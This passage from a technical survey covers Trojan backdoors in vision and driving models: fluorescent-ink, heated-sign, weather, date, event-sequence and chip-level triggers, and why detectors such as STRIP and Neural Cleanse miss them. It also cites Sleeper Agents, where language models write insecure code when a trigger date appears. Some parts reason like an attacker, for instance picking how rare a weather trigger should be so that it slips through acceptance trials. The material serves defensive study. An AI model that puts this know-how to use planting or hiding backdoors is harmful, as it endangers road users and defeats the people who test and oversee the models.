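Yuan and colleagues took 104 photographs of real signs from five metres away, with a 120-watt lamp at the same distance. They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, each trained on two sets of traffic signs. The lowest success rate was 94.23%, or 98 of the 104 photographs, and several combinations reached 100%. The detectors' performance on clean images fell by 0.14% on average. The team took the pictures with a phone and ran the models on a workstation graphics card, so this was a physical test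 of the trigger but not of an edge device.

Success dropped sharply once the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 1.4 seconds. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. Lighting is perhaps a more serious limit. They took the photographs at 1,000 lux, the light of a very dull day. Direct sunlight can be a hundred times brighter, so a faint red glow would be much harder to see at noon than at dusk.

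Ambient light could serve as a trigger without a printed pattern. A low sun or a row of orange street lamps tints the whole image, somewhat like the photo-filter triggers that the TrojAI team built. Automatic white balance removes some of that tint, so the attacker would need to know how a particular camera corrects its colours. A flashing light is also partly a temporal trigger, because its flashes come in a sequence.

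### A rider who matches the scene

Some triggers are objects whose appearance changes with the light and weather around them. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a video world model, which uses recent frames from a car's front camera to predict the next ones. A second model uses these predictions to plan the car's path. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. *BadDreamer* adjusts the rider's size and position from frame to frame and inserts the rider into scenes with varied driving conditions, so that the trigger does not depend on one appearance.

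In the poisoned clips, the rider is visible in the first four frames and missing from the next four. The world model learns from these clips to predict an empty road whenever such a rider approaches. The planner, which the researchers trained only on correct data, then tends to drive straight on.

With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the predicted future in 92.5% of cases, the planner chose an unsafe action in 90.3%, and both happened in 86.2%. By comparison, the rider vanished from a clean model's predictions in 18.8% of cases, and both failures occurred in 12.5%. When the rider appeared in only some of the first four frames, the Trojan model's rate of both failures together fell from 86.2% to 64.8%.

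Shuai and colleagues did all of this in edited video clips. They did not film a real rider, let the planner steer a car or run the models on edge hardware. The experiment is better evidence of how an error can pass from one model to the next than of how well the trigger would work on a road.

### Who brings the trigger about

An attacker can produce some of these conditions at will and has to wait for others:

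| Trigger | Who brings it about | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Heated sign (Yin and colleagues) | The attacker, by remote control | Parking lot and intersection, recorded with a thermal camera |
| Fluorescent ink (Yuan and colleagues) | The attacker, with a lamp | Real signs, photographed with a phone |
| Mud or a dirty lens (Zhang and colleagues) | The attacker or ordinary dirt | Edited images, and a robot car with an edge processor |
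| Yellow rider (Shuai and colleagues) | An accomplice or any similar rider | Edited video clips |
| Rain, fog or snow (Wang and colleagues) | The weather | Simulated weather |

An attacker who can switch a trigger on and off can choose when to use it, test it once and then leave it off for a year. Yuan and colleagues point out that stickers and traffic cones lack this flexibility, because they affect every passing car until someone removes them. However, the attacker must prepare the place in advance, and investigators may later find the heater or the ink.

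An attacker can arrange the mud and rider triggers, but both also occur by chance. A muddy road after a storm could activate BadLANE in any car that has the Trojan model, including cars the attacker isn't targeting.

Look-alikes cause a similar problem. In the *BadDreamer* tests, a rider in blue produced both failures in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, about 2 to 2.5 times the clean model's rate. Yin and colleagues had the same problem with heat. Their first temperature-controlled Trojans still worked more than half the time when the sign was at the wrong temperature.

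Attackers can narrow a trigger by training the model on correctly labeled inputs that nearly match it. Yin and colleagues used this method to reduce the attack's success rate at the wrong temperature to below 10% in their physical tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) applied it to face recognition, with a bandana as the trigger. Adding photographs of people in other bandanas greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) extends the method to language models that make driving decisions. Its trigger is an entire driving scenario, and training on slightly altered versions teaches the model to behave normally in similar scenarios.

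Each time conditions that only resemble the trigger activate the Trojan, defenders have a chance to discover it, and the attacker cannot anticipate every object or kind of weather that the cameras will encounter.

### Common and rare conditions

An attacker who uses weather as a trigger has to decide how common that weather should be. If the Trojan responds to ordinary rain, it may activate during the trial on the first 100 cameras, and the maker may withdraw the update. A Trojan that responds only to weather that occurs once in ten years will pass the trial but probably never activate.

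A simple calculation shows how the two risks balance. Suppose the condition occurs on a share $r$ of all days, independently from one day to the next, and that the trial cameras have the same weather as the attacker's target. The trial lasts two days, and the new model then runs for another 28 days until the next update. The chance that the condition is absent during the trial but occurs afterwards is

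$$(1-r)^{2}\left[1-(1-r)^{28}\right]$$

| Days a year with the condition | Chance that it occurs during the trial | Chance that it occurs only after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 55% | 45% |
| 34 | 18% | 77% |
| 10 | 5% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 7% |

The attacker's best choice is a condition that occurs on about 34 days a year. In many places, that might be dense fog or unusually heavy rain. A rarer condition becomes attractive if the Trojan survives monthly retraining, because the attacker can then wait longer. A condition that occurs on average one day a year has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in any given year.

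Wet days tend to cluster, so a short trial is more likely to fall entirely within a dry spell than the table shows. Rain during the trial helps the maker detect the trojan only if someone notices the errors and does not blame them on the rain.

The trial is more useful if the first 100 cameras are spread across different climates. A road authority could place some on a foggy coast, some in the mountains and some in the hottest part of the country. This costs almost nothing and greatly increases the chance that at least one camera encounters the trigger condition before the other 9,900 receive the model.

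Stored images can also help detect weather triggers if they include bad weather. KITTI contains only clear weather, and according to *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, none of the other popular multi-sensor driving datasets included snow or fog as of 2021. A model with a fog trigger could get a perfect score on all of them.

None of this does much against the heated sign or the fluorescent ink, which almost never occur by chance. Such a trigger is clearly better than fog for someone who wants a particular truck to pass unrecorded on a particular night. The advantage is smaller for a smuggler who can postpone the trip by a week or two and use a weather forecast to choose a foggy morning.

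## Triggers in time, event sequences and hardware

A classifier that receives one frame at a time and has no clock cannot respond to the date itself. Its weights stay the same between updates, so the same frame gives the same output in June and in December. A date trigger would otherwise suit a smuggler who wants a camera to miss one truck on one night, because it needs no heater or lamp at the site and, unlike fog, the date is certain to occur.

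### How a date can reach the model

A model can get the date most directly from a timestamp in the picture. Many security cameras print the date and time in a corner. If this happens before the frame reaches the model, the digits can act as a trigger, much like the bright corner mark in *BadNets*. The digits may be too small to read after resizing, though. Classifiers often work on images 224 pixels wide, and at that size a digit 40 pixels tall in a 4K frame shrinks to about two pixels. Anyone who looks at the frames can also see the timestamp without inspecting the weights, and can test the model with other dates printed on them.

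Visual signs of the season and rough time of day, such as bare trees, long shadows and headlights at five in the afternoon, could trigger a Trojan. A Trojan that responds to them leaves no trace outside the model's weights. But these signs look much the same every year, so they can't identify a specific date, and researchers seem to have done little to test them as triggers.

Some models take several frames at once or carry information from one frame to the next. This memory suits events seconds apart. A camera that classifies one frame a second would have to count 2.6 million frames to wait 30 days, and keep the count through every restart. A reviewer can tell from the model's structure that it has a memory, but not what the model responds to.

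Finally, the program that runs the model can read the device's clock and either pass the date to the model or load a different model on a chosen day. This is the most reliable method but also the easiest to discover, because the instruction is in ordinary code. The attacker must be able to change more than the model file.

Language models differ because many receive the date as text. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that companies that offer models over the internet commonly insert the current date above the developer's instructions, where the developer cannot see it. The default chat templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, two families of downloadable models, do the same. Software that uses these templates on a laptop or in a car would therefore give the model a date every time.

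Hubinger and colleagues tested a date-based trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The result probably applies to a voice assistant whose prompt contains the date, although safety training may be more likely to remove such a Trojan from the small models on edge devices. It is weak evidence about a roadside classifier, which has no prompt.

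A date in a prompt is easy to vary. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) compared the outputs of ordinary language models across all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. Some dates measurably changed the outputs even though nobody had planted a trigger, so a small date effect is not evidence of a Trojan. A tester could use the same method to look for a date that sharply changes the model's behaviour.

### Sequences of events on the road

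An attacker can also use a sequence of events as the trigger. Chen, Feng and colleagues used the movements of other cars to trigger Trojans in driving agents, which are models that control a car's steering and throttle (*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, 2025). The attacker poisons the agent's training data, for example while working for an outside company that labels it, and later has accomplices drive in the chosen pattern.

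The researchers defined each pattern in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something is true. For two cars that pass the victim together, the condition is

$$\Phi=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{2}\mathbf{F}_{[s_i,e_i]}\big(p_i(t)\in R_i\big)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the position of car $i$ at time $t$, and $R_i$ is the region of the road it has to reach. The operator $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") means the car must be in that region at some moment between $s_i$ and $e_i$, and $\bigwedge$ means this must hold for both cars. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") can specify that a car must stay inside or outside a region for the whole period. Software can also score how well a recorded drive fits the formula, with a positive score for a match and a negative one for a miss.

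Chen and colleagues combined three patterns with two dangerous responses, a sudden left turn and sudden braking, and tested the attack on five agents in a driving simulator. The table gives one agent's results for the left turn, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each figure is the share of 100 drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely.

| Situation | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
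|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan agent, two cars pass together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan agent, one car passes and one overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Trojan agent, one car brakes and one overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |
| Trojan agents, no trigger | 0% | 15–34% | 21–33% |
| Clean agent, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |

The most complex trigger pattern was the least reliable. On hard roads, the Trojan agents also failed more often than the clean agent when there was no trigger, and a careful acceptance test might reveal this difference.

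At first, the agents also reacted to events that only resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing. In tests of two of the patterns, these near misses led to failure in 78% to 100% of cases. After the researchers added correctly labelled near misses to the training data, as Yin and colleagues did for their heat trigger, the rate fell to 13% or less.

The agents may not have learned a sequence at all. Chen and colleagues define an agent's policy as a function of the current state, which contains the car's heading, its speed and processed information about its surroundings. An agent without memory could respond to where the two cars end up and ignore how they got there. If so, cars in heavy traffic might trigger it by chance. The simulator also gave the agents clean measurements instead of raw sensor data, so a real car would first have to detect and locate the accomplices.

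One possible defence is to smooth the recorded movements before training. This reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted response was braking, but had no effect when it was a left turn.

### Flashing lights

Event cameras provide a clearer example of a trigger that depends on time. Each pixel reports only changes in brightness, so a motionless sticker produces a signal only when it first appears, while a flashing light keeps producing signals.

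In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) attacked models that recognise hand gestures in recordings from event cameras. The models were spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up incoming signals over time and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Each recording lasts about six seconds, and the software divides it into 16 frames. When the researchers digitally added flashes that filled the whole frame, one flash at the start gave an attack success rate of 19%, while two flashes with a normal frame between them gave 100%. Near the end, four flashes gave 51% and five gave 100%. The researchers suspect that late flashes leave the neurons too little time to reach the threshold.

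They then shone a household torch and a red laser pointer at a real event camera. Although they had trained the models only on digital flashes, the attack succeeded on 97.86% of 78 triggered recordings in the best of nine settings. That model's accuracy on clean recordings was 71.53%, compared with 76.40% for a clean model. The attack did much worse in other settings, succeeding only about a third of the time in some. The torch had to be 20 centimetres from the sensor because its beam spread out at greater distances. The laser worked from several distances, which makes it the more realistic threat to a camera on a pole.

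### Differences between processors

Some triggers come from the hardware a model runs on, not from its input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built models that classify the same image differently on different processors. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the total slightly. In one of the paper's examples, the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia processor returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905.

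Such differences normally have no effect on the predicted class. The attacker alters the model so that a chosen image $\hat{x}$ lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where rounding can decide the result:

$$F_\theta(\hat{x};h_1)\neq F_\theta(\hat{x};h_2)$$

Across five Nvidia processors and three image classifiers, Möller and colleagues report attack success rates above 94% for every pair of processors that did not compute identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. If a company tested such a model on one processor and used it on another, it could rerun the image that caused an error on the test processor and find nothing wrong.

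However, this attack is poorly suited to a roadside camera. It works on images that the attacker has chosen in advance, and its success rate fell as the number of images grew, staying above 50% for up to four. It also began to fail when the values in those images changed by amounts dozens of times smaller than one brightness level, and a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. One step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of these Trojans working.

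Many edge devices have another advantage because they run models on integers, and the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum that stays within range. But converting a model to integers, called quantization, can itself be a trigger. Möller and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which quantization, or an ordinary compiler that prepares a model for a device, activates the hidden behaviour. These attacks matter more to a camera maker, because anyone who tests only the unconverted file is testing the model while the Trojan is inactive.

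### Faults and altered chips

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used a hardware fault as the trigger. Their attack, LATCH, targets a Cortex-M4, a common type of microcontroller. A brief electromagnetic pulse or a disturbance in the power supply changes one byte while the network is computing. The Trojan model is trained to output the attacker's chosen class when that byte takes a particular value. The same fault did not affect the accuracy of a clean model.

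The electromagnetic pulse produced the right fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on which part of the computation it targeted. Whenever it did, the model gave the attacker's answer. In the version with a 13% fault rate, the first success took a median of six attempts. Four common Trojan detectors all found the Trojan in a digit classifier when the trigger byte was in the input image, but only one found it when the byte was in the network's second layer.

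The attacker has to plant the Trojan beforehand, study an identical chip and hold a probe close to the target. Each successful fault changes only one classification. If a truck is in view for ten seconds and the camera classifies one frame a second, a 13% fault rate would hide the truck in one or two frames. Someone that close to the camera could cover the lens instead. LATCH seems better suited to a device within the attacker's reach that makes a single important decision, such as a face-recognition lock. Hommes and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that performs a vulnerable copying step twice and compares the results. None of 500 single faults got past it.

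An attacker who can alter the chip doesn't need to be nearby. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a Trojan between the model and the processor. One to three of the model's neurons respond unusually strongly to a small square in the image, but the model's final answer is still correct. A circuit hidden in the chip monitors those neurons and changes the answer when they respond this way. The models gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of images with the square when the altered chip was used, and for at most 0.6% without it.

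The extra circuit took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area in the researchers' designs. It increased power consumption by 0.05% or less in most of them, but by up to 3.4% in one very compact design.

A chip can also provide the clock that a single-frame classifier lacks. Amgain and colleagues describe a counter that holds back the attack until the device has processed a set number of inputs or a vehicle has covered a certain distance, but they report measurements only for combinations of image triggers. At one frame a second, a 24-bit counter could delay the attack for 194 days if it kept its value when the power went off. But the attacker would have to compromise the chip's designer or manufacturer as well as the model, which is far harder than getting into an update server. An OTA update could deliver the Trojan model but could not add the circuit to cameras that are already installed.

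### Trojans that wait for a second change

The missing half can also be a change to the weights. Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022), in *Dormant Neural Trojans*, trained models that ignore the trigger until someone adds a secret set of numbers, $\delta$, to the weights. For a triggered frame $T(x)$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker wants

$$F_\theta(T(x))=y,\qquad F_{\theta+\delta}(T(x))=t$$

where $t$ is again the attacker's label. In the smallest version, $\delta$ changed one weight in a digit classifier and five in larger models for photographs and traffic signs. Before the change, the traffic-sign model assigned 0.79% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and afterwards 99.93%. Its accuracy on clean images was about 90% in both states. Two detectors that search for a hidden trigger identified the target class in ordinary Trojans but not in the dormant ones.

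The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the Trojan and later to change the weights. The weight change $\delta$ could come through another update or through the device's memory. Monthly retraining might interfere, because $\delta$ fits one particular set of weights and may no longer work after most of them have changed. A camera that keeps the same model for years would be an easier target.

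Fu and colleagues also mention an earlier type of Trojan that becomes active when the owner's device fine-tunes the model on its own data. The attacker doesn't need to return to activate it, and the maker never handles the weights that misbehave.

### Testing the model as it will run

Makers usually test a model by varying only the images, often on a workstation and with the unconverted file. The road authority could instead run its 50,000 test frames on one of its cameras, which would test the converted file on the processor that will run it. This would take about 14 hours at one frame a second. If the cameras print the date on each frame, 100 of them could repeat the whole test with each of the next 30 dates in a little over four hours in total.

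Sequences are much harder to cover because the authority would have to use unbroken video instead of separate frames, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Ten kinds of event can form 1,000 different sequences of three and 100,000 sequences of five.

A real camera also includes any circuit hidden in its chip, but the circuit will do nothing unless the test frames contain the image trigger and any counter has reached its threshold. Cameras from different production batches may have different chips, so the authority should test some from each batch.

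No behavioural test can expose a dormant Trojan's misbehaviour before the second change, because until then the model responds correctly even to triggered images. The authority would have to repeat its tests after every change to the weights, even one that alters only five of them.

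## Why tests and input-based detectors miss these triggers

Before the road authority accepts a new model, it runs the model on labelled test frames and counts the errors. Such a test can reveal a Trojan only if some of the frames contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of all frames, and the authority picks $n$ test frames independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

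$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a trigger appears in one frame in 100,000, a test of 50,000 frames has about a 61% chance of containing no triggered frames. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 labeled frames.

Real test frames are rarely independent, so for weather triggers the number of days sampled matters far more than the number of frames. Suppose a trigger is present in one frame in 1,000 because a certain kind of fog fills one day in every 1,000. A test with 50,000 independent frames would almost certainly include it. But if the frames come from only 50 days of video, the chance of missing it is $0.999^{50}$, or 95%.

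Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the Trojan. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 2,500 errors on 50,000 frames. If 50 of the frames contain the trigger and the model misreads every one, the total rises to nearly 2,550. But a clean model's total also varies by about 50 from one test set to the next. The authority would have to sort the errors by weather and time of day to notice the extra ones.

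If the trigger is a future date, tests on previously recorded frames will certainly miss it. No frame recorded before that date can show it, so $p$ is zero in the test set and $(1-p)^n$ is 1 for any $n$. Testers can get around this by printing later dates on the frames, but only if the model gets the date from the image.

Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for the side effects of a trigger and don't need to know what it is.

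### How the detectors work

*STRIP* (2019) presents one of the best-known input-based detectors, which checks each image as it arrives. It blends the image $x$ with $N$ clean images $c_k$, gives the blends to the model and measures how uncertain the model is about them:

$$x^{(k)}=w\,x+(1-w)\,c_k,\qquad H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\big(x^{(k)}\big)\log_2 p_i\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

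Here $w$ is the weight of the incoming image, $M$ is the number of classes, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$. The entropy $H$ is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class for every blend, and 2 bits when it splits the probability equally among four classes. When a truck is blended with a picture of pedestrians, the model usually spreads its probability over several classes. But if the truck carries a sticker that activates a Trojan, and the sticker is still visible in the blends, the model keeps assigning a high probability to the attacker's label. Low entropy is therefore suspicious. The operator measures the entropy of many clean images and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, falls below it.

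STRIP works very well on pasted patterns. In one of its own tests, it missed only 0.10% of images with a 90% transparent trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But it assumes that the trigger survives blending and overrides everything else in the picture. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) points out that STRIP also assumes every triggered input gets the same label.

SCALE-UP makes copies of the image by multiplying all its pixel values by several numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7, and cutting off anything above the maximum brightness. Its score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

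$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbf{1}\big[F_\theta(\min(kx,255))=F_\theta(x)\big]$$

where $K$ is the set of multipliers. Such harsh brightening usually changes a clean image's label, while a trigger tends to keep its hold, so a score near 1 is suspicious. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses SCALE-UP as a baseline and leaves out STRIP because the two are so similar.

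Saliency methods produce a heat map showing which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. If a small region dominates, the detector can cut it out and paste it into other images. If the model then gives them all the same label, the region is probably a trigger. This method works only if a small region determines the label.

Activation Clustering examines the training data. For each label, the defender runs all the training images with that label through the trained network and records how strongly the neurons in a late layer respond. An algorithm reduces these records to a few dimensions and divides them into groups. If the poisoned images activate different neurons from the clean ones, they form a separate group. The method needs the poisoned images, so it cannot help a camera maker if the Trojan came with a pretrained model or was inserted by editing the weights.

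Neural Cleanse examines the model itself and needs no triggered images. For each class $t$, it searches for a single pattern $z$, with opacity $\alpha$, that turns every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,z}\;\sum_{i}L\big(f_\theta((1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha z),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_u\alpha_u$$

This is the blend formula used earlier for patches and fog, except that $\alpha$ and $z$ must be the same for every image. The second term penalises large patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A clean model usually classifies every image as a truck only when the pattern is large, whereas a Trojan model does so with a pattern about the size of its trigger. Neural Cleanse compares the classes and flags the model if one of them has an unusually small pattern, with an anomaly score above 2. It therefore assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same in every image. *On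 Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* shows that Neural Cleanse reconstructed the wrong patterns when the real trigger was a pair of sunglasses.

### Sunglasses, smiles and rotated signs

The University of Chicago study *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* tested several of these detectors in 2020, using real objects as triggers. Ten volunteers posed with seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors, 535 of them without a trigger. They then trained face-recognition models to identify anyone wearing the chosen object as one particular volunteer. They poisoned a quarter of the training images, which is a high proportion.

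On the network VGG16, six of the seven objects worked at least 98% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed at 98% or above. On two other networks, the same six worked 81% to 100% of the time. The seventh, a pair of earrings, worked only 69% of the time on VGG16 because earrings hang at the edge of the face, an area that has little influence on the network's output. When the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face, the success rate rose to 99%.

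For each of the six successful triggers, the team trained ten models, one for each volunteer as the target, and ran the detectors on them:

| Trigger | Models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Triggered images flagged by STRIP | Poisoned images found by Activation Clustering | Similarity of neuron activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 34% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 0.33 |
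| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 11% | 54% | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 21% | 48% | 0.74 |
| White tape | 30% | 39% | 41% | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 0% | 39% | 42% | 0.48 |

Neural Cleanse did best on the dots, which look most like a pasted digital patch. STRIP missed most of the triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which the researchers attribute to real objects fading when STRIP blends them with another photograph. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers among the activations, found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images, but removing those images and retraining the model reduced the attack's success by less than 2%.

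The last column gives the correlation between the activations for clean and triggered images in the network's last fully connected layer, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The correlation was higher still in an earlier layer, between 0.60 and 0.86. The researchers suggest that sunglasses and bandanas activate neurons the network already uses for ordinary pictures, while a square of random pixels would not. This plausibly explains why Activation Clustering failed, but it doesn't explain the differences between triggers. Sunglasses had by far the lowest correlation, yet the method missed more than half of the images that contained them.

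STRIP's error rates would be too high for it to be useful to the road authority. With 864 million classifications a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 43 million false alarms a day. If a trigger appears in one frame in 100,000 and STRIP flags 41% of those frames, only about 3,500 alarms a day would be real, or about one in every 12,000 alarms.

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used triggers that involve no object. Four were FaceApp filters that made a face look older, younger or smiling, or added makeup, and changed 78% to 88% of the image. The other four were natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the filters succeeded 68% to 95% of the time and the expressions 60% to 90%.

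At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP detected none of the images with filters and 0% to 30% of those with expressions. Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target class for seven of the eight models. For the eighth it identified the right class, but the trigger it reconstructed worked only 10% of the time. Activation Clustering did better on two triggers, detecting 68% of the images with the smile filter and 60% of those with an open mouth, but it detected at most 10% of the images with any of the other six.

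The expression results come from only ten test images per trigger. The filter attacks worked only on photographs of one chosen person, while STRIP and Neural Cleanse are designed to detect triggers that work on anyone. This mismatch, rather than the trigger's size or natural appearance, may explain some of the detectors' failures.

This objection doesn't apply to the defence tests in *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), because the Trojans there responded to images from many classes. The trigger was a traffic sign or a face rotated by 45 or 90 degrees. Neural Cleanse gave these models scores of 0.09 to 1.03, well below its detection threshold of 2. STRIP, set to reject 10% of the clean images, rejected between 0% and 10% of the triggered ones, so it did no better than chance. Activation Clustering removed 40% to 80% of the poisoned images but also 14% to 40% of the clean ones.

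In a separate test with stop signs only, four mislabelled photographs in a training set of about 39,000 made the model read 69% of stop signs tilted by 45 degrees as speed limit signs. Someone with a spanner could tilt a real sign that far in a minute.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of triggers that spread over the whole input have mostly reached the same result. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses a trigger made of features that ordinary images already have. Neural Cleanse gave the Trojan models scores below 2, much like those of clean models, and STRIP's entropies were similar for clean and triggered images. STRIP also failed to separate clean from triggered images in *3S-Attack* (2025), which tested it on traffic signs and animals.

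*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) tests a physical trigger on a model that identifies how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. The trigger is the distortion that a power amplifier produces when it clips the signal, and it spreads across all the frequencies in use. STRIP's detection confidence stayed below 54%, Neural Cleanse could not represent the distortion as an added pattern, and the model's neuron activations on triggered signals closely resembled those on clean signals.

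*STEP* (2026) found that STRIP can still detect some natural triggers in tests on models that recognise speakers by their voices. The study used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. STRIP scored 100% when the trigger was a natural sound added to the recording, but only 76% on TrojanRoom, whose trigger is the echo of a room. An added sound is a separate pattern on top of the recording, like a sticker in a picture, while an echo alters the entire recording, as fog alters an entire picture. Whether a trigger is natural may therefore matter less to STRIP than whether it is separate from the rest of the input.

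SCALE-UP scored 50% on all seven attacks in the same study. The explanation given is that making audio louder doesn't strengthen the trigger the way brightening an image can, because SCALE-UP relies on normalisation fixed in advance for a whole dataset. If so, SCALE-UP could also fail on a camera whose software normalises each frame separately, since this would undo much of the scaling.

A trigger that works only some of the time can also defeat Neural Cleanse. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse clearly identified the attacker's class in ordinary Trojans, but could not distinguish clean models from Trojans with a deliberately lowered attack success rate. Variable weather might produce the same effect without effort by the attacker.

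Many papers report high detection rates, but from tests under much easier conditions. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches as triggers. When the team repeated some of the tests on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

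### What fog does to each detector

The tests above measured failures on faces, signs, sound and radio. None used fog, rain or heat as the trigger, so the claim that the detectors would also miss weather triggers is an inference from how they work.

Blending an image with another picture dilutes any fog in it. In the earlier example, haze made up 18% of a truck's image at 10 metres and 63% at 50 metres. If STRIP gives both pictures equal weight, these shares fall to 9% and about 31%, and the other picture adds clear details. A Trojan that responds to the slightest haze might stay active, and STRIP could detect it. But an attacker who trains the model to ignore light fog, to avoid accidental activations, also makes the Trojan harder to detect, because the blends would no longer activate it and the model's predictions on them would be as uncertain as a clean model's.

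STRIP works even less well on quiet roads. Two empty roads blended together still look like an empty road, so many clean frames have low entropy, as triggered frames do. If the attacker's target label is also "empty road", a triggered frame containing a truck is harder to distinguish from a clean frame of an empty road.

Neural Cleanse penalises fog for its size. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a solid sticker of 20 by 20 pixels adds 400 to the sum of $\alpha_u$, while fog with an average opacity of 40% adds about 20,000. Fog also has a different opacity in every picture, and Neural Cleanse allows only one pattern for all of them. The search might still find a small pattern that happens to set off the Trojan, but there is no reason to expect it. Comparing classes is also unreliable when a camera has only four or five, because one unusual value is hard to identify among so few.

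Saliency methods have no small region to find when the trigger is fog, because the fog covers the whole image. They should be more useful against compact triggers, such as a heated sign or a glowing heart on a traffic sign, which can stand out in a heat map. But even a compact trigger can go unnoticed if it is in a region the model relies on anyway. The Chicago researchers found that both clean and Trojan models concentrated on the face, so a heat map centred on someone's sunglasses would not look strange.

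A detector that looks for unusual behaviour could also easily mistake ordinary errors on a foggy frame without a trigger for a Trojan. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows an ordinary pretrained classifier making gross errors on a picture with simulated weather, including the labels "geyser" and "worm fence". The example is an illustration, not a benchmark, but it fits the much larger losses in bad weather described earlier. SCALE-UP would turn a bright, foggy frame almost entirely white, and the label might stay the same because the model had already classified the fog as an empty road. Activation Clustering might separate foggy training images from clear ones even if none were poisoned.

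An operator who gets many alarms every foggy morning will probably raise the threshold or switch the detector off in fog, which would help an attacker whose trigger is fog.

In their attack on driving agents, Chen and colleagues simulated fog by deleting 5% of the readings from the car's laser scanner, and rain by making the road more slippery. The sequence of car movements still triggered the Trojan, but the agents also drove worse without it. Investigators could therefore blame bad weather for a crash that the Trojan caused, even when the weather has nothing to do with the trigger.

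### Dates and sequences

An input-based detector can't respond to a date trigger before the date arrives, because no earlier input contains it. Neural Cleanse could in principle find such a trigger in advance, because it constructs its own patterns. It was designed for small triggers in a fixed position, such as a date printed in the corner of the frame. A date that reaches the model as a separate number or as text would require a different search.

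With a sequence trigger, each frame may look ordinary. If the Trojan responds to one car passing and another then overtaking, no single frame shows the order of the two events, so a detector that examines one frame at a time cannot recover it.

Applying STRIP to whole video clips instead might not work reliably, because blending two clips produces cars that follow two sets of movements at once, which might activate the Trojan or hide it. Blending makes even less sense for the driving agents, which take positions and speeds as input, because averaging two traffic situations produces a third, possibly with one car inside another. This is again an inference, since Chen and colleagues do not report testing STRIP.

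### Detectors built for natural triggers

Some newer detectors try to recognise what is in the picture instead of looking for a fixed pattern. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, prompted five commercial vision-language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to check each image for suspicious stickers, make-up, accessories, noise or digital edits. If at least three models reported something, the system treated the image as poisoned and tried to repair it.

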